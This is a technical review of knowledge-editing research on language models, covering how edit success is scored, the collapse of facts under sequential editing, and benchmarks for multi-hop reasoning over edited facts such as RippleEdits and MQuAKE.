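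With teacher forcing, the unedited model already scores well, as it does on UniEdit, so a method's gain over the unedited model is more informative than its score. AlphaEdit gains 50 points with both teacher forcing and the judge, while RLEdit's gain falls from 48 points with teacher forcing to 25 with the judge. Teacher forcing therefore inflates every score, but it exaggerates the improvement much more for some methods than for others.

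Free generation isn't a conclusive test of an edit either. Gu and colleagues offered edited models a choice between the old and new answers, and the models picked the new one much less often than their usual scores suggested. In one example, a model wrote "DC Universe", as the edit intended, but chose the old answer, "New Gods", when offered both. They conclude that such edits change what a model outputs without replacing what it had stored. A weaker reading is that the edit works for one form of question and not for another.

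### Newer methods tested with free answers

Several later papers have dropped teacher forcing, but they define a free answer differently. *CrispEdit* (2026) stays close to the 2025 protocol in its main tests, with the same stopping rules, a limit of 40 tokens and GPT-4o-mini as judge. *EtCon* (2025) is stricter about the output. It prompts the model to reason step by step, and a judge reads everything the model generates until it stops.

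*HoReN* (2026) lets the model generate its own tokens, but still cuts the output at the right answer's length and counts matching tokens. In the experiment with Llama 3 8B, this kind of scoring gave four of the five methods more than 90 percent on the bare question.

Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, report both kinds of score for their method, GLIME, and for AlphaEdit. GLIME trains on each new fact together with some earlier edits and with unrelated pairs of better and worse answers, which are meant to preserve the model's normal way of writing. On a corrected version of MQuAKE, after a long series of edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 91.2 percent with teacher forcing and 60.4 percent with free generation, while GLIME scored 93.7 and 83.0 percent.

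GLIME's smaller drop is encouraging, but its test without teacher forcing counts an answer as correct if the target appears anywhere in the first 16 tokens, so the endless Röntgen answer would pass. GLIME's advantage also depends on the model and the questions. On zsRE with Qwen2.5 7B, its score fell from 94.8 percent with teacher forcing to 41.7 percent without it.

### Reading a reported success rate

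- What does the unedited model score on the same questions with the same scoring? If the paper doesn't say, a high number means little.
- Did the model see any part of the right answer during the test? Look for "teacher forcing" in the appendix or the code.
- Where did the output end? A cut at the right answer's length hides everything the model would have said next.
- Does a partly right answer earn partial credit?
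- If a language model judged the answers, do its instructions treat repetition as an error?
- Did the test prompt differ from the one used for the edit?
- How many edits had the model received before the test, and what was its locality at that point?

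## Retaining facts through many updates

A model that stays in service needs new facts every month, and each update changes weights that earlier updates have already changed. In this process, called sequential editing, later updates can make the model lose facts from earlier ones. The changes can also add up until the model answers hardly anything correctly, a failure called model collapse. In the test with 1,000 QAEdit edits, no method both kept most of the new facts and left unrelated answers unchanged.

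### Half a million questions from Wikidata

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) introduced WikiBigEdit, a benchmark for much longer series of updates. Software builds the benchmark in seven steps.

1. It compares two snapshots of Wikidata and separates new or changed triples from unchanged ones.
2. It drops triples that are circular, contain non-Roman characters or very long names, or give several objects for the same subject and relation.
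3. It pairs each changed triple with one that has a similar subject and relation but a different object, to test locality.
4. It joins changed triples into two-hop chains. For example, podcasts are named after the iPod, and Apple manufactures the iPod.
5. Language models turn the triples into questions. A two-hop question leaves out the middle entity, here the iPod.
6. GPT-4o-mini rewrites each question, once plainly and once in the voice of a character such as a detective or a pirate.
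7. A final filter removes questions that omit the subject or relation or give away the answer.

The first version has 506,035 questions in eight steps, covering February to July 2024. The steps contain between 26,790 and 121,754 questions each.

Many of these facts are not recent. One question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, a medieval Persian scholar. The second step may also remove some typical real changes. For example, if a snapshot lists both López Obrador and Sheinbaum as Mexico's head of state, the filter drops the fact.

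Thede and colleagues list 82 percent of the questions as unsolved by the models they tested, yet those models score 41 to 50 percent before any update. The experiments use the EasyEdit package, which used teacher forcing at the time, so partial credit for matching tokens may explain the difference. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for estimating what the models know.

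### How editing methods fared

In Llama 2 7B, the accuracy of ROME and MEMIT fell to nearly zero within the first 250 edits. WISE was about as accurate as retrieval for almost 500 edits, but within 10,000 edits its accuracy had fallen to that of the unedited model. The same happened in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

Since MEMIT had written 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once, Thede and colleagues also tried larger batches. With all 10,000 edits in one batch, Llama 2 did not collapse, but it answered fewer of the edited questions correctly than before the edits. With batches of 1,000 or 5,000, the first batch worked and later ones ruined the model. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports a better result for single batches. On CounterFact, batch editing of Llama 3 8B Instruct still worked with 10,000 edits, while sequential editing did much worse. A developer could therefore go back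 to the original weights whenever new facts arrive and edit in the whole list as one batch, but each round would take more computation than the last.

WISE's decline could mean that the model forgot its edits or that it stopped learning new ones. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes these possibilities by comparing performance on the earliest and latest quarters of a series of edits. In a version of Qwen3 that also processes images, fine-tuning did much better on recent edits than on early ones, which indicates forgetting. WISE did about equally badly on both. The paper suggests that WISE's accumulated edits interfere with one another.

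### Merging adapters

Thede and colleagues also tested two simple forms of LoRA fine-tuning. In one, they trained the same rank-4 LoRA on each step's questions and answers in turn. In the other, they trained a LoRA on one step and then merged the result with the weights from before that step:

$$W_{\text{merged}}=\alpha W_{\text{base}}+(1-\alpha)W_{\text{adapted}}$$

With $\alpha=0.75$, the model keeps a quarter of the change from each step. The merged weights are the starting point for the next step.

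The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over all eight steps and over five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Method | Edited questions | Rephrased | In a character's voice | Two-hop | Locality questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| One LoRA throughout | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |
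| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |

The single LoRA did well for roughly the first 100,000 updates, then declined to the level of the unedited model or below. Merging learned less at first but did better than the single LoRA after about 100,000 updates, with very little forgetting. With $\alpha=0.5$, which keeps half of each change, accuracy started higher and then declined more. A LoRA of rank 64 was less stable than one of rank 4 and made Mistral 7B fail completely.

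The last column counts correct answers, whether or not they changed. Merging raised accuracy on the locality questions by 10.7 points, compared with 17.9 points on the training questions. Much of the gain on the training questions may therefore come from practice with short questions and answers. Some locality questions may also repeat facts from the training set, because the software draws them from both changed and unchanged triples.

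### What the retriever had stored

Retrieval's 97.1 percent score is weak evidence of how well it would work with ordinary documents, because the memory holds the exact question–answer pairs used in the test. The retriever compares the user's question with the stored questions, so the closest match to an edited question is normally that same question, with its answer attached. The scores for rephrased questions are more informative, but even there the memory contains a similar question with a short, correct answer, which a news archive would rarely contain.

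As with MeLLo, accuracy on rephrased questions from earlier steps fell as the memory grew. Retrieval also roughly doubled the time needed to answer.

Retrieval helped little on two-hop questions. The retriever found both facts for only 10 percent of them, probably because the questions don't name the entity that links the two facts. The models also did about as well with one fact in the prompt as with both. Thede and colleagues did not test a method that searches again after each step of reasoning, as MeLLo does.

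### A theory of damage in weak directions

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why small edits might do so much damage. They collect the vectors that a layer produces for $n$ sample texts and calculate the directions in which these vectors vary, from strongest to weakest. The singular value $\sigma_k$ measures the total variation along direction $k$, so a typical vector has a component of about $\sigma_k/\sqrt n$ in that direction. If an edit changes the component by $c_k$, the change relative to its usual size is

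$$R_k=\frac{|c_k|}{\sigma_k/\sqrt n}=\frac{\sqrt n\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k}$$

With 10,000 sample texts, $\sqrt n$ is 100. A strong direction with $\sigma_k=500$ then has a typical component of 5, and a weak one with $\sigma_k=0.05$ has a typical component of 0.0005. An edit that changes both components by 0.01 gives an $R_k$ of 0.002 in the strong direction and 20 in the weak one, so the change is 0.2% of the typical component in the strong direction and 20 times the typical component in the weak one.

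The argument rests on three assumptions:

- The model's vectors vary very unevenly, with some extremely weak directions. Ren and colleagues call this dimensional collapse. In layer 30 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the largest singular value was over 100 million times the smallest.
- A single edit is small enough for a linear approximation to describe its effect.
- The directions stay roughly the same while edits accumulate.

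If successive edits also push the same way, $R_k$ grows in proportion to their number. Ren and colleagues present the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis, and they found that the third assumption soon fails because the weak directions shift quickly and, with ROME, even the strong ones do. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the ten strongest directions in layer 30 scored 0.27 after 20 ROME edits, but still scored 0.97 after 1,000 AlphaEdit edits.

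An edit with a large $R_k$ may do no harm, because the model may not use the weak direction for anything. Ren and colleagues tested for a link by comparing $R_k$ with performance at several points in a series of edits. The correlation with reliability was −0.96 for MEMIT, −0.86 for ROME, and −0.20 for AlphaEdit, where it was not statistically significant. The strong correlations are limited evidence that a large $R_k$ causes the damage, because both grow with the number of edits, and anything else that grows with each edit would correlate with the damage too.

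The measurements also look odd. After one edit to Llama 3.1, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all changed the vectors in layer 30 by an average of 9.00, and their average changes in layers 10, 15, 20 and 25 also match to two decimal places. In layer 31, the changes were only 0.53, 0.03 and 0.05. Different methods should not produce identical changes, and such a large change in layer 30 should affect the next layer. Something other than the edits, such as a mismatch between the texts compared before and after editing, may have caused much of the measured change. If so, the finding that one edit pushes $R_k$ above 1 in nearly every direction is unreliable.

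### AlphaEdit and stored text after many edits

The experiments in the same paper don't depend on the theory. The models answered freely, and a larger model judged the answers. The table gives reliability in percent for zsRE edits to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. SCR, which three of the paper's five authors had introduced earlier, selects a stored fact and adds it to the prompt.

| Method | 10 edits | 500 edits | 1,000 edits | Full set |
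|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 73 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMIT | 74 | 71 | 0 | 0 |
| WISE | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AlphaEdit | 83 | 80 | 74 | 69 |
| SCR | 97 | 91 | 85 | 84 |

MEMIT withstood 500 edits here but collapsed after about 250 in Llama 2, so the number of edits it can handle depends on the model and the settings. WISE scored almost the same as the unedited model from the first edit on, which suggests that its edits rarely took effect.

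AlphaEdit was by far the most durable of the weight edits in this model, but in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B its reliability fell to about zero over the full series. Its reliability also depends on how strongly it penalizes large weight changes. In Llama 3.1, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 lowered reliability for single edits from 86.6 to 65.0 percent but raised reliability after the full series from 37.2 to 66.7 percent. *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) describes the tradeoff in general terms. Preserving every earlier fact exactly would require more and more constraints, while loosening them lets earlier facts and general abilities degrade. The paper's method, RLSEdit, replaces strict constraints with penalties for moving too far from the original weights and from stored reference facts.

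After the full series, AlphaEdit's portability was 8.6 percent, compared with 46.4 percent for SCR and 3.7 percent for the unedited model. On ELKEN, a dataset in which each update is an event involving several facts, AlphaEdit correctly answered 14 percent of the questions about consequences, compared with 53 percent for SCR.

Ren and colleagues then gave the edited models the same retrieved facts that SCR uses. After the full series of edits, the model edited with AlphaEdit scored 26.8 percent on portability, compared with 46.4 percent for the unedited model with SCR. The edits had apparently made the model worse at using text in its prompt.

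The paper's formula defines locality as unchanged answers, but its main tables count correct answers, as He and colleagues' comparison does. A separate check compares the wording of answers before and after editing. After a series of updates, 46.0 percent of answers were identical with SCR, 67.2 percent with WISE and 1.3 percent with AlphaEdit. The main table for the reasoning model shows no change in unrelated knowledge with SCR, which scored 15.5 before and after, although SCR changed the wording of more than half the answers. Some of the reworded answers may mean the same as before.

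### Reasoning models

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B writes out its reasoning before it answers. After 100 sequential edits, its reliability was 46 percent with AlphaEdit and 90 percent with SCR.

Ren and colleagues also tested the model on five sets of mathematics problems before and after editing. It averaged 53.5 percent before editing. With ROME, the average fell to 50.7 percent after 10 edits and to zero after 100. With MEND, it fell to zero after 10 edits. With AlphaEdit, it was still 53.1 percent after 100 edits. The AlphaEdit result doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that weight edits consistently damage core abilities, at least for a series of 100 edits.

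Written reasoning can also undo an edit. One edit was meant to make the model name Dagobert, instead of the correct Oedipus, as the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited model began with "Dagobert?" but, after further reasoning, settled on the Frankish king Clovis I. A test that scored only the first word would have counted this edit as a success.

### Editing time and answering time

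AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per edit and 0.83 seconds per question. SCR needed almost no time to store a fact but took 1.67 seconds per question with 100 facts in memory and 1.75 seconds with 1,000. AlphaEdit therefore takes less time overall once users have asked about 15 to 17 questions per edited fact. A busy service would pass that point quickly, so SCR's advantage there is its accuracy.

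### Twenty facts, one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied a much shorter series and varied the training text. They invented facts such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C" and taught Qwen3-4B twenty of them, one at a time. For each fact, they trained a new rank-16 LoRA and merged it fully into the weights before starting the next.

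In one condition, the training text repeated the fact in two fixed formats. In the other, it consisted of 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in a particular situation, and contrasts with what people normally expect. The test used new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. Strict grading required the right conclusion, in this case that the vessel would melt. Lenient grading also accepted answers that only stated the fact.

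Right after learning a fact from repeated statements, models scored 26 to 28 points higher under lenient grading than under strict grading, so they could often recite a fact without being able to use it. When they learned from varied examples instead, the difference was 3 to 4 points. This matches the earlier results with rewritten sources.

After updates on all twenty facts, the model trained on repeated statements correctly answered 1 percent of questions about the first nineteen under strict grading, while the model trained on varied examples answered 46 percent. With a second set of invented facts, the figures were 2.9 and 36.8 percent. Distillation from a teacher, a copy of the model with the fact in its prompt, fell in between, at 13 percent when the teacher wrote the training answers and 27 or 31 percent when the student did.

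O'Neill and colleagues taught the model one fact and then ten others, varying the two stages separately to find out which training text mattered. They repeated this for 24 different first facts. The table shows strict accuracy on the first fact after the model had been taught the ten others.

| Training for the first fact | Later facts from repeated statements | Later facts from varied examples |
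|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by 37.6 points on average (95 percent confidence interval, 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the first fact made no clear difference (−2.4 points; interval, −9.2 to 4.1). Whether a model retains a fact therefore depends mostly on how developers teach the facts that follow, so teaching the fact itself well isn't enough.

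The cause may be the size of the weight changes rather than the variety of the text. O'Neill and colleagues note that 24 training steps on one sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, a difference they did not control for. Training on varied examples also did considerable damage, lowering the model's average score on a mix of 100 mathematics, knowledge and formatting questions from 81.0 to 62.3 percent after twenty facts. The researchers did not replay earlier facts. Replay might have helped, as it did in web-scale training.

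### Forgotten answers that leave a trace

Some forgotten facts were still partly present in the weights. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the probability the model gave to a sentence stating each fact. They looked at 54 cases in which the model had learned a fact from repeated statements and later failed every question about it. In the median case, 69 percent of the original increase in log-probability remained. More than two-thirds of the wrong answers contained material from facts taught later, so the newer facts seem to have displaced the older ones in the model's answers without erasing them from the weights.

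The evidence is indirect. Because the statements have similar forms, later training could keep an old statement's probability high without preserving the fact itself. O'Neill and colleagues did not show that anyone could recover the lost answers, but they cite related work by Holmov and colleagues, who reversed over 70 percent of ROME and MEMIT edits by switching off less than 10 percent of the edited weights. In that case, the original facts had survived the edits.

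### Where the explanations agree and conflict

Much of this evidence suggests that limiting the total change to the weights helps. Merging keeps a quarter of each change and holds up longer than ordinary LoRA training, and a stronger penalty on large changes helps AlphaEdit over a long series of edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that two newer methods, UltraEdit and RLEdit, made 20,000 edits in 200 batches without collapsing. Both rescale each update using running statistics from earlier edits, and performance collapsed immediately without this step. However, a judge accepted only 57 percent of UltraEdit's answers in Gu and colleagues' test.

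*More Edits, More Stable* attributes this stability to updates that stay limited in size and become nearly orthogonal, meaning that they point in unrelated directions and interfere less. O'Neill and colleagues tested orthogonality directly in their twenty-fact series. They kept each fact's LoRA separate and added a penalty to the training loss:

$$\lambda\sum_{i<k}\lVert A_iA_k^\top\rVert^2$$

The rows of $A_k$ are the input directions to which the new LoRA responds, so the penalty is zero when these directions are at right angles to those of every earlier LoRA. The measured overlap fell from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale where 1 means identical. There was little overlap to remove, since two random sets of 16 directions in this model's 2,560 dimensions would overlap by about 0.006. Accuracy on questions that required using an earlier fact was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent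 without it, too small a difference to count as an improvement. The model still failed more than half of these questions, so nearly unrelated input directions are not enough to prevent forgetting.

Researchers also disagree about which directions matter. Ren and colleagues emphasize the weakest directions in the model's vectors, while *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to damage to the strongest directions of the weight matrices. Its method, REVIVE, removes the parts of an update that would disturb those directions, and it improved both editing and general abilities over long series of updates. The two papers analyze different objects, so both could be right. But Ren and colleagues' measurements of the strongest directions fit the second explanation at least as well as their own, since these directions changed quickly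 under ROME, which collapsed, and hardly at all under AlphaEdit, which did not.

The two theories also do not directly address how the training text affects retention. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) supports the view that the text matters. It taught new facts through stories and reasoning exercises in five successive batches, and accuracy on earlier batches declined only modestly.

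The studies conflict partly because they measure different failures. After 100 ROME edits, the reasoning model could not solve any mathematics problems, so its loss of facts was part of a general breakdown. The Qwen3 model trained on varied examples was damaged but still worked. When O'Neill and colleagues put the facts back in its prompt, it answered 77 percent of the questions that required using them. Testers can distinguish these cases by asking about each fact right after the update, again at the end of the series, and then with the fact in the prompt. To separate the effect of the training text from the effect of the weight changes, researchers would have to vary the training examples while holding the size of each weight change constant.

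## Applying an edited fact in further reasoning

A model can keep a new fact through many updates and still fail to use it. Editing a model to say that Claudia Sheinbaum is president of Mexico should also change its answers to questions that use an alias, ask for the fact in reverse, or require reasoning from it, without changing its answers about Mexico's capital or Sheinbaum's birthplace.

### RippleEdits

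*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduces RippleEdits, a benchmark built around six tests of this kind. The table shows them applied to the Mexican edit and to the paper's example, an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

| Test | Mexico's president is Claudia Sheinbaum | Nicholas Carminowe is Prince's sibling |
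|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Which country does Sheinbaum lead? | Who is Carminowe's sibling? |
| Compositionality I | Where was Mexico's president born? | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? |
| Compositionality II | Who is president of the country where Frida Kahlo was born? | Who is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records? |
| Subject aliasing | Who is president of the United Mexican States? | Who is a sibling of Prince Roger Nelson? |
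| Preservation | Does not apply, since Mexico has one president at a time | Which sibling does Prince have besides Carminowe? (Tyka Nelson, as before) |
| Relation specificity | What is Mexico's capital? (as before) | Who is Prince's mother? (as before) |

In Compositionality I the edited fact is the first step of the chain, and in Compositionality II it is the second.

The benchmark's statistics list 4,000 edits, although the abstract gives 5,000. Half are facts that had recently been added to Wikidata, and the rest are false versions of older facts. Of the false ones, 1,000 are about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 are about subjects with frequently viewed Wikipedia pages. Hand-written rules and templates for 54 relations produce an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit. Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had taken effect and questions for which the model had known the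 original answer, so few of the errors are due to failed edits or gaps in the model's knowledge.

ROME, MEMIT and MEND had average scores between 38 and 66 percent on models of up to 20 billion parameters. Starting the prompt with "Imagine that" and the new fact did better. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, this method scored 82.5 percent on the edits to random subjects, compared with 48.7 for ROME. Aliases caused little trouble in any setting. Logical generalization depended heavily on the subject. After ROME edits, GPT-J answered 53.8 percent of these questions correctly for random subjects and 5.5 percent for popular ones, which have many more connected facts.

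The relation specificity results are the most worrying. In GPT-2 XL, the three methods preserved only 34 to 39 percent of the tested facts about the edited subject that should have stayed the same. ROME's locality in the same model was 75 percent on CounterFact, but CounterFact tests locality on facts about other subjects. ROME changes the output for the subject's own key, so the subject's other facts are most at risk.

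### MQuAKE and its corrections

MQuAKE, which appeared two months before RippleEdits, tests longer chains. It has about 9,200 chains with invented edits and 1,868 with real changes. For example, after an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister, one question is who the British prime minister is married to. Each chain follows two to four links between common Wikidata entities, drawn from 37 relations. GPT-3.5 phrased each chain as a question in three ways.

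Before editing, GPT-J could recall every fact in the test chains but answered only 40.5 percent of the questions that required combining them. After weight edits, Zhong and colleagues measured accuracy of about 7 percent on such questions, even though the edited models usually gave the new fact when asked for it directly.

Most later papers used a subset of 3,000 chains with invented edits. *DeepEdit* (2024) reports that 998 of the subset's answers are wrong when all the edits are applied together, because an edit from one chain changes a step that another chain assumes is unchanged. For example, one edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, while a different chain depends on his real citizenship. A few edits contradict each other: Nintendo makes the Ford Mustang in one, and Fiat makes it in two others.

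*MQUAKE-REMASTERED* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) audited the benchmark more fully. Contradictions among edited chains affect 14 chains at 100 edits, 265 at 1,000 and 998 at 3,000. Another 672 questions omit a step in all three phrasings. One asks "What religion is Albert Mohler associated with?" when it should ask about the religion of his employer. The audit also found that 76 percent of the chains with real changes are corrupted, but only when testers make 100 edits and then also ask about chains they have not edited. The original protocol skipped those chains, so scores that followed it were not affected by this problem.

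There are now several repaired versions of MQuAKE. *DeepEdit* deletes 998 chains, leaving MQuAKE-2002, and the original team released a corrected subset in September 2024. The remastered version keeps nearly all the chains. A language model rewrote its questions, and for each question the software hides any edits that conflict with it. Edits can be hidden only if a method stores them as text, so there is a separate set of 6,334 chains for methods that change weights.

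The repair changes scores most for methods that work well. With 1,000 edits and Vicuna-7B, MeLLo scored 14.4 percent on the original subset and 14.6 percent on the remastered version. GWalk, the auditors' own method, looks up edits in a graph of subjects and relations, and its score rose from 36.1 to 57.4 percent. Older comparisons on this subset therefore probably understate the differences between methods.

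### Consequences from mined rules

*Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, June 2026) extracts logical rules automatically, whereas Cohen and colleagues wrote theirs by hand.

1. Software finds the entities in the questions of an existing editing benchmark and retrieves facts about them from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia.
2. AMIE3, a rule-mining program, searches these facts for patterns. One example in the paper is

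$$\text{spouse}(X,Y)\land\text{citizenship}(X,Z)\Rightarrow\text{nationality}(Y,Z)$$

3. For each original question, the software picks the rules that share a relation with its facts. A language model uses the rules and facts to write a new question with an answer.
4. The edited model answers the original questions and the new ones.

If an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, the rule above implies that her husband is Australian too.

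The researchers tested fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes, ROME, and Knowledge Neurons, which changes individual neurons associated with a fact. They used only GPT-2 models, the largest of which has 1.5 billion parameters. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for questions based on the English part of MLaKE, a multilingual editing benchmark, and on the real changes in MQuAKE.

| Method and model | MLaKE, direct | MLaKE, entailed | MQuAKE, direct | MQuAKE, entailed |
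|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 medium | 16.4 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 1.9 |
| ROME, GPT-2 large | 10.2 | 6.1 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 medium | 15.2 | 0.9 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 large | 24.6 | 0.5 | 9.1 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL | 17.2 | 0.6 | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| Knowledge Neurons, GPT-2 XL | 1.3 | 14.3 | 4.7 | 18.5 |

The paper's headline gap of up to 24 percent comes from the largest drop, from 24.6 to 0.5. But the direct scores are so low that most of the edits seem to have failed, and a model cannot reason from a fact it never learned. The paper also gives no scores for unedited models.

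The questions are another problem. One sample question, derived from a rule about which pages share a thumbnail image, asks for Carl Sagan's occupation and expects the answer "author", which a model can give without any edit. This may explain why Knowledge Neurons did better on the entailed questions than on the direct ones. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues call its results promising, but a method that barely changed the model would also leave it able to answer such questions. Mining rules makes it easy to produce tests for new subjects, though someone would have to check that the answers depend on the edits.

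### Why edited weights fail on chains

To answer "Who is president of the country where Frida Kahlo was born?" without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to identify Mexico internally and then retrieve its president. A transformer runs through its layers once for each token, in a fixed order. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Biran and colleagues that models identify the intermediate entity in early layers and complete the second step in later ones. Suppose ROME has written Sheinbaum's name into layer 5, but the model identifies Mexico only at layer 10. By then the computation has passed the edited matrix, and a later layer can still supply "López Obrador". *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* likewise reports that when a question does not name the subject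 directly, models tend to retrieve the fact from deeper layers than those that editing methods usually change.

He et al. tested this on GPT-J with 599 two-step questions from MQuAKE, using a prompt that discouraged written reasoning. The first two columns give the percentage of these questions answered correctly, and the last gives locality on CounterFact.

| Edited layers | Edited fact is the first step | Edited fact is the second step | Locality |
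|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

When the edited fact came second in the reasoning, edits to later layers worked better, even though they generalized much worse to rephrased questions about the fact alone (28.1 percent at layer 20, compared with 79.7 percent at layer 5). This is strong evidence that the model looks up the second fact in its later layers.

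Writing the same fact into six layers raised the average over both kinds of question from 16.1 to 31.6 percent. All of the gain came from questions where the edited fact is the second step. The edited answer is also the final answer to those questions, so a model that gives it too readily scores well without reasoning. The collapse in locality suggests that this happened often, and He and colleagues list overuse of the edited answer among ROME's failures.

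A second cause is that the model may not combine facts from its weights even before editing. The unedited GPT-J knew every fact in the chains but still failed on about 60 percent of the chains. Editing one fact cannot give the model the ability to combine facts. GPT-J may also have learned some of its correct answers directly, since many texts state where a country's president was born. An edit that changes who is president would leave that separately learned birthplace in place.

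The model's inability to combine facts predates the edit, so it cannot explain the fall from 40.5 to about 7 percent. Reading the old fact explains only some of the remaining errors. When Cohen and colleagues sorted samples of 200 failures after ROME edits, the model had given the original answer in only 20.5 to 27 percent of them. In the rest, it declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer, which suggests that the edit damaged the model or only partly connected the new fact to others. These samples cover all six tests, so the shares for chains alone may differ.

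A tester can narrow down the cause by asking the same multi-step question before the edit, after it, and with the new fact in the prompt. Letting the model write out its steps should help with both problems, because "Claudia Sheinbaum" then appears in the text before the model retrieves her birthplace. However, reasoning models sometimes revert to the old fact while reasoning.

### Methods that work at answer time

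Some recent methods still try to extend an edit to related facts. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to guide these further edits and targets logical generalization, which it describes as the hardest part of RippleEdits. Most of the newer methods that score high on questions that require chaining facts leave the weights unchanged and change how the model arrives at its answer.

*EchoEdit* (Shi, Huang et al., 2026) builds a small graph of facts for each edit. It takes the edited fact's neighborhood from Wikidata and adds related entities that the model recalls. The model then writes a rule for which of these facts to update or remove. At answer time, a planner trained on GPT-4o's output splits the question into steps. The system answers each step twice, once from the graph and once from the model with the edit in its prompt, and a checker chooses between the answers if they disagree. If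 neither answer is valid, the planner rewrites that step.

The table gives accuracy in percent with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. DecKER, the strongest earlier method, plans the reasoning before filling in the facts.

| Method | MQuAKE, real changes | MQuAKE, invented edits (corrected subset) | RippleEdits, random subjects | RippleEdits, popular subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 45.3 | 7.1 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
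| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 7.4 | 9.1 | 8.2 |
| MeLLo | 58.9 | 11.6 | 33.5 | 26.2 |
| DecKER | 81.7 | 58.2 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| EchoEdit | 89.4 | 68.6 | 53.7 | 53.1 |

The weight edits probably scored higher on real changes partly because Llama 3.1 had already learned some of the facts. EchoEdit has a large lead here, but with Qwen2.5 7B, a method called EditCoT slightly beat it on the real changes, 75.3 to 74.8.

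Without the graph, EchoEdit's accuracy on the invented edits falls from 68.6 to 32.8 percent. The graph and both benchmarks draw their facts from Wikidata, so EchoEdit can look up unchanged links that other methods must recall from the model's weights. The MQuAKE auditors raised the same concern about earlier graph-based methods. Developers whose facts are not in Wikidata can expect a smaller gain.

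Most methods, like MeLLo, follow a single chain of steps, so one early mistake can make the later steps wrong, as Li, Tian and colleagues note in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Editing via Critic-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning*. Tree of Editing (Guo, Sun and colleagues, *Mitigating Error Accumulation in Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, 2026) follows several chains at once. From each point it generates up to three subquestions, scores how much each helps with the original question, and continues from the best two. A small separate model compares the language model's answer with the closest stored edit. If the two appear unrelated, the system keeps the model's answer; otherwise it uses the edit.

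With Llama 3 8B, the search method reached 53.1 percent accuracy on MQuAKE's invented edits, compared with 30.4 percent for MeLLo and 4.0 percent for ROME. Accuracy dropped to 38.1 percent when Llama itself judged whether an answer conflicted with an edit. The full method scored only 27.9 percent on a set of longer questions that tests generalization. On one GPU, the search takes two to three times as long as following a single chain, but running it on four GPUs in parallel removes most of the delay.

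### What one changed fact leaves open

All these benchmarks depend on someone being able to say what should follow from an edit. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* that it is often impossible to determine this. They treat editing as a case of belief revision, the philosophical question of how a rational person should change their beliefs on learning something new, and list 12 unsolved problems.

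A new fact can fit many possible worlds. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, either man could have the other's nationality, or both could come from a third country. Edits that only deny something leave especially many possibilities, as when "López Obrador is no longer president of Mexico" leaves his successor unspecified. The right conclusion also depends on what else the model believes and on the claim's source, which an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" leaves out.

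Other consequences are only probable. Learning that a newly discovered species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but experts may disagree about how much. The rule about spouses and nationality is also only probable. An Australian's husband is often Australian, but Valerie Hobson's new citizenship does not determine her husband's.

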